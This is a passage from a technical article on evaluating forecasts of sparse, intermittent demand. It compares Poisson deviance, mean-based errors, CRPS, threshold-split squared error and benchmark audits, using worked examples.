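When the actual is zero, the first term is zero and the penalty is 2f. A forecast of 3 for a region with no requests therefore has a penalty of 6, and a forecast of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.2.

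Expected Poisson deviance is lowest when the forecast equals the mean, even if demand does not follow a Poisson distribution. If the true mean is μ and the forecast is f, the part of the expected deviance that depends on f is 2 × (f − μ × ln f). Its slope, 2 × (1 − μ/f), is negative when f is below μ, zero when f equals μ and positive when f is above μ.

Squared error and Poisson deviance belong to the same family. Taggart restates a general result that, under mild conditions, every score that rewards the mean has the form

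S(f, y) = ½ × ( φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f) )

where φ is a convex function, one whose slope never decreases, and φ′ is its slope. Squared error comes from φ(t) = 2t² and Poisson deviance from φ(t) = 4t × ln t. The rate at which the slope rises sets the weight of errors at each volume. It is constant for squared error and proportional to 1/t for deviance, so a small error of a given size costs about 100 times as much at a volume of 2 as at 200.

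Poisson deviance measures errors relative to the scatter expected of Poisson counts. When the forecast equals the true mean, the expected deviance per sample is 1.00 at a mean of 200 and 1.14 at a mean of 2, so quiet regions contribute about as much to the score as busy ones. But the expected deviance falls for very sparse series, to 0.30 at a mean of 0.05.

The main weakness is that a forecast of exactly zero receives an infinite penalty if even one request arrives. This can happen with models that round their forecasts to whole numbers. A score of 0.8 also has no everyday meaning, a drawback that *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* acknowledges for its own size-weighted loss.

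### Comparing forecasts with the underlying mean

Steven Prestwich and colleagues take a different approach in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*. They compare each forecast with the mean of the process that generates the demand, m, instead of the demand that happened to occur. The mean-based versions of MAE and MAPE are

mMAE = (1/n) × Σ |m − f|

mMAPE = (1/n) × Σ |m − f| / m

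When errors are divided by the series mean, m, a zero actual doesn't cause division by zero, because m is zero only if the series never has any demand. A forecast of m scores well on all the mean-based measures.

In one of their simulations, demand occurs in 20% of periods and is almost always for a single unit. They compare three forecasts. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast part of the way towards each new actual value, a variant of Croston's method smooths order sizes and the gaps between orders separately, and the third forecast is always zero.

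| Measure | Exponential smoothing | Croston variant | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.201 |
| Mean squared error | 0.169 | 0.163 | 0.202 |
| mMAE | 0.074 | 0.032 | 0.201 |

The forecast of zero has the lowest MAE. The Croston variant has the lowest squared error, but only 4% lower than exponential smoothing, because most of the error is chance. Comparing the forecasts with the true mean removes that chance error, and the Croston variant is then less than half as far off as exponential smoothing.

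On real data, nobody knows m. Prestwich and colleagues suggest estimating it with a moving average over earlier and later values, a regression, or the average of the whole series. The ranking of models then depends partly on this choice, and a model that resembles the evaluator's smoothing method has an advantage.

Another of their simulations shows how this can go wrong. Demand is either 0 or 1 and has a 30% chance of switching each period, so busy and idle spells tend to last. Squared error ranks exponential smoothing ahead of the Croston variant (0.245 against 0.264), but its mean-based version reverses the order (0.028 against 0.013). Prestwich and colleagues consider the first ranking wrong because they treat the superiority of Croston's method on intermittent demand as an axiom.

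But exponential smoothing is responding to a real pattern here. The chance of demand is 70% after a period with demand and 30% after an idle period. A forecaster who uses these probabilities has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for one who always forecasts 0.5. If the errors are instead measured from the overall mean of 0.5, the better-informed forecaster scores 0.04 and the other scores a perfect 0. Mean-based measures are therefore most useful in simulations, where the evaluator can know the mean for each period given all the information a forecaster could have.

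### Forecasts given as distributions

If a model gives a probability for every possible count, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can assess the whole distribution. For counts it is

CRPS = Σ (F(k) − 1(y ≤ k))², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

where F(k) is the forecast probability of k requests or fewer, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the actual is at most k and 0 otherwise. The true distribution has the lowest expected score, and zero actuals need no special treatment.

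In a region with a mean demand of 0.3, a forecaster who believes the mean is 0.3 and one who believes it is 0.1 both have a median forecast of zero, so their expected absolute error is the same, 0.30. CRPS distinguishes the two forecasts, with expected values of 0.23 for the first and 0.26 for the second. However, CRPS is in units of demand, like MAE, so busy regions count more in a pooled score.

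Evaluators can also score selected quantiles. *fable.intermittent* (2026), which benchmarks methods for intermittent series, uses RMSSE for the mean and scaled scores for five quantiles from 0.5 to 0.995. The score at 0.5 is equivalent to MASE. The paper leaves out lower quantiles because most models forecast zero for them on most series. The upper quantiles matter to people who stock parts and want shortages to be rare.

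### The five samples again

The next table applies several of these measures to models A, B and C. Model C forecast 3 requests for the region that had none and was right everywhere else. MASE needs past data, so the table assumes that the naive forecast had average absolute errors of 0.7, 1.5, 2.5, 7 and 16 requests in the five regions. Poisson demand with means of 0.5, 2, 5, 40 and 200 would give roughly those errors, and the mMAPE row uses the same means.

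| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE | 6.5% | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| MASE | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Log ratio, all five samples | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Log ratio, root mean square without the zero | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0 |
| MAAPE, with 0/0 counted as 0 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Poisson deviance | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| mMAPE | 46% | 29% | 100% |

All but one of these measures can be computed with the zero included, but they don't all rank the models the same way. C is the best model by WAPE and the worst by MASE, Poisson deviance and mMAPE. WAPE is the only measure that ranks A above B.

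The measures differ in how much weight they give to small and large volumes. Suppose forecasts are 10% too high in a region with 2 requests and in one with 200, so the errors are 0.2 and 20 requests. The table shows how many times larger the penalty is in the busy region under each measure.

| Measure | Penalty at 200 / penalty at 2 |
|---|---|
| MAPE, log ratio, MAAPE | 1 |
| MASE, Poisson demand | about 10 |
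| WAPE, Poisson deviance | 100 |
| Squared error | 10,000 |

WAPE and Poisson deviance give the same ratio here but rank A and B differently, because deviance grows faster than the percentage error. Doubling a small percentage error doubles its contribution to WAPE but roughly quadruples its deviance. The largest percentage errors tend to occur at low volume. A's errors on the actuals of 0 and 2 make up 81% of its deviance but only 19% of its total absolute error.

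An evaluator who thinks that every missed request matters equally should accept WAPE's ranking on these samples. Deviance is more useful for checking which model estimates demand better, but five samples are too few to tell. Forecasts of the true means would have an average deviance of about 1 in these regions, so chance could easily explain the difference between 0.80 and 0.68.

### Splitting squared error at a chosen volume

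Evaluators who exclude small actuals often want a score that reflects performance at high demand. Taggart provides one that uses every sample and still rewards the mean. His method splits squared error at a chosen volume a into a lower part and an upper part, which add up to the ordinary squared error. The upper part is

S_upper = (y − a)² × 1(y ≥ a) − (f − a)² × 1(f ≥ a) − 2 × (y − f) × (f − a) × 1(f ≥ a)

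where each 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It comes from the general form above, with a function φ that is flat below a and equal to 2(t − a)² from there on.

If a = 10 and the forecast is 20 for a half-hour in which 3 requests arrive, the first term is zero because the actual count is below 10. The second term is −(20 − 10)² = −100, and the third is −2 × (3 − 20) × (20 − 10) = 340. The upper part is therefore 240 of the total squared error of 289.

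| Forecast | Actual | Squared error | Lower part | Upper part | With exclusion below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 289 | 49 | 240 | not scored |
| 3 | 20 | 289 | 189 | 100 | 289 |
| 25 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | not scored |

The upper part equals the full squared error when the forecast and the actual value are both at least 10, and zero when both are below 10. When they are on opposite sides, the split depends on the decisions that the forecast would have affected. For example, many investors might each face a different fixed cost and invest only if the forecast revenue exceeds it. An investor with a cost of 15 would invest on a forecast of 20, and would lose 12 if revenue turned out to be 3. Squared error is proportional to the average of such regrets (losses or missed profits) over all possible costs, and the upper part includes only costs of 10 or more.

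In a region with a Poisson mean of 10, the exclusion threshold made a forecast of 12.3 look better than the true mean. When the evaluator keeps the low actuals, they count against the higher forecast, and the true mean again scores better. The expected upper part is 5.4 for a forecast of 10 and 10.7 for a forecast of 12.3.

For the five samples, A's mean squared error is 22, of which 1.2 comes from samples below 10 and 20.8 from those above. B's is 87.4, of which 0.2 comes from samples below 10 and 87.2 from those above. This split shows that B was better at low volume and A at high volume, while keeping every sample.

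Taggart's larger example compares two forecasting systems on 10,000 simulated cases. The first is more accurate below 10 and the second is more accurate above it. Their mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, do not differ significantly. The lower parts of those errors are 0.61 for the first system and 2.65 for the second, and the upper parts are 3.53 and 1.36. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce. Taggart suggests using the first system when both forecasts are below 10, the second when both are above, and perhaps the average of the two otherwise.

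For a given outcome, the upper part is the same for all forecasts below a. In the region with a mean of 10, a forecast of 0 has the same expected upper part as a forecast of 10, so an evaluator should report the lower part too. A gradual weight can also replace the sharp boundary at a. For daily rainfall in Sydney, Taggart uses a weight that rises from 0 at 35.8 mm to 1 at 42.2 mm.

Absolute error has a simpler split. The upper part is the absolute error after raising every forecast and actual below a to a. If a is 10, a forecast of 20 for an actual of 3 counts as an error of 10. This split rewards forecasting the median. Evaluators can split CRPS in a similar way by weighting the terms of its sum.

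### Separate scores by prior volume

A single score gives quiet and busy series fixed weights, while separate scores for groups of series let readers choose their own. Nejadettehad, Mahini and Bahrak (2019), in *Short-Term Demand Forecasting for Online Car-Hailing Services Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, report separate scores for ride requests in five groups of Tehran regions, ranging from under 400 requests a day to over 1,600. RMSE is higher in the busier groups and MAPE is lower, but neither trend shows that the models work better in one group than in another. Comparing methods within each group is more informative, and the recurrent neural networks beat the other methods in all five.

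The study still omits most of the city, because it divides Tehran into 256 squares and keeps only the 64 that averaged at least 300 requests a day, or about three per 15-minute interval. An evaluator could add a sixth group for the other 192 squares and assign every square to a group by its demand in the training period.

Each group's results should include the total over- or under-forecast as well as an error measure. A's forecasts add up to 263 requests, 6.5% above the actual total, and B's to 220, 10.9% below it. Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, recommend reporting this bias by series and forecast horizon, because opposite errors in two regions can cancel out in the total. *Automobile demand forecasting* uses bias only as a check, since a model with large errors in both directions can have no bias.

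### Sparse series in two public benchmarks

*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, September 2026) shows how little sparse series can count in a pooled score. It audits GIFT-Eval and BOOM, two benchmarks for forecasting models trained in advance on many different series, and counts the zeros in each window, the stretch of a series that a model must forecast.

| Windows | Share of windows | Share of target points | Share of target volume |
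|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval, at least 40% zeros | 24.2% | 12.3% | 6.74% |
| GIFT-Eval, at least 80% zeros | 12.0% | 3.96% | 0.28% |
| BOOM, at least 80% zeros | 1.6% | 0.86% | 0.30% |

The last two columns are averages over the benchmarks' data sets, weighted equally. GIFT-Eval divides its CRPS by target volume. If a model's error in the windows with at least 80% zeros doubled from 100% to 200% of their volume, the normalised score, averaged over the data sets, would rise by only 0.28 percentage points.

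Sparse windows have a larger share of the error than of the volume because their errors are larger relative to demand. If the error were 100% of volume in sparse windows and 10% elsewhere, sparse windows would still contribute only 2.7% of the total error, despite being an eighth of the windows. A model could therefore rank highly while forecasting them badly. BOOM has few sparse windows, so even a different measure would reveal little about them.

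Many decisions about sparse series depend only on whether an event occurs. A service visit, for example, costs the same for one fault as for three. Schoess and von Wangenheim therefore test how well 12 models rank the 64 periods in a window by their chance of an event, using retail, taxi and web data. Their main score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On each data set, no model's standard forecasts score more than 0.031 above a simple reference, such as the past event rate for each day of the week.

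Part of the problem is that seven of the models use the median as their forecast. The median is zero whether an event has a 1% or a 49% chance, so it can't rank one period above the other. Averaging the forecast quantiles instead improved the ranking for most of these models. It also improved the scaled RMSE of TimesFM-3 on simulated demand.

The test uses only windows that contain both events and zeros, so it selects windows by their actual values. This selection does not favour inflated forecasts in the usual way, because raising every forecast in a window by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But the test cannot show whether a model can predict that a window will have no events.

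### Longer periods

Summing demand over longer periods also reduces the number of small actuals. A region with a Poisson mean of 0.3 per half-hour has a mean of 14.4 per day and 101 per week. If the forecast equals the true mean, its expected absolute error falls from 148% of mean demand for half-hourly totals to about 21% for daily totals and 8% for weekly totals.

The longer period should match the decision the forecast is used for. Weekly totals suit a company planning how many drivers to recruit, but they hide timing errors that matter to a dispatcher. Even on daily totals, a model that predicts the evening's requests for the morning gets a perfect score. The forecasts should also be means, so that they add up to the expected total.

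For spare parts, an evaluator can test the stock decisions that forecasts lead to. Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, argue that per-period forecast errors are unsuitable for judging forecasts of intermittent demand. Using Royal Air Force demand data, they set stock levels from each method's forecasts and compared the target service level with the one achieved. Croston's method, a variant of it and a resampling method clearly performed best. The result depends on the stock rule as well as the forecasts, so it applies best to organisations that order in a similar way.

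### Undefined scores and the meaning of zeros

Most of these measures still fail in some cases, such as a WAPE for a group with no demand, a MASE for a series that never changed, or a deviance for a forecast of exactly zero. An evaluator should report how many series and how much demand each case affects. Leaving out a model's infinite scores without comment would improve its overall score by removing its worst errors. If the evaluator replaces forecasts of zero with a small number such as 0.01, the report should give that number, because it determines the penalty. With an actual of 1, the deviance is 7.2 for a forecast of 0.01 and 11.8 for a forecast of 0.001.

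Kazemzadeh and Naderi also ask evaluators to state what share of a company's series the forecasts cover, and not to assume that results for clean data apply to the products left out. Their rules are sensible but untested on sparse data, because their synthetic sales never fall below 16 units a day.

Evaluators should also explain what a zero means in their data. In the web-traffic data that Schoess and von Wangenheim use, 79% of the zeros are missing values, because the source file replaced every gap with a zero. They disclose this and repeat their main comparisons on windows without missing values. No accuracy measure can correct for such gaps, because the score depends on an actual value that nobody observed.
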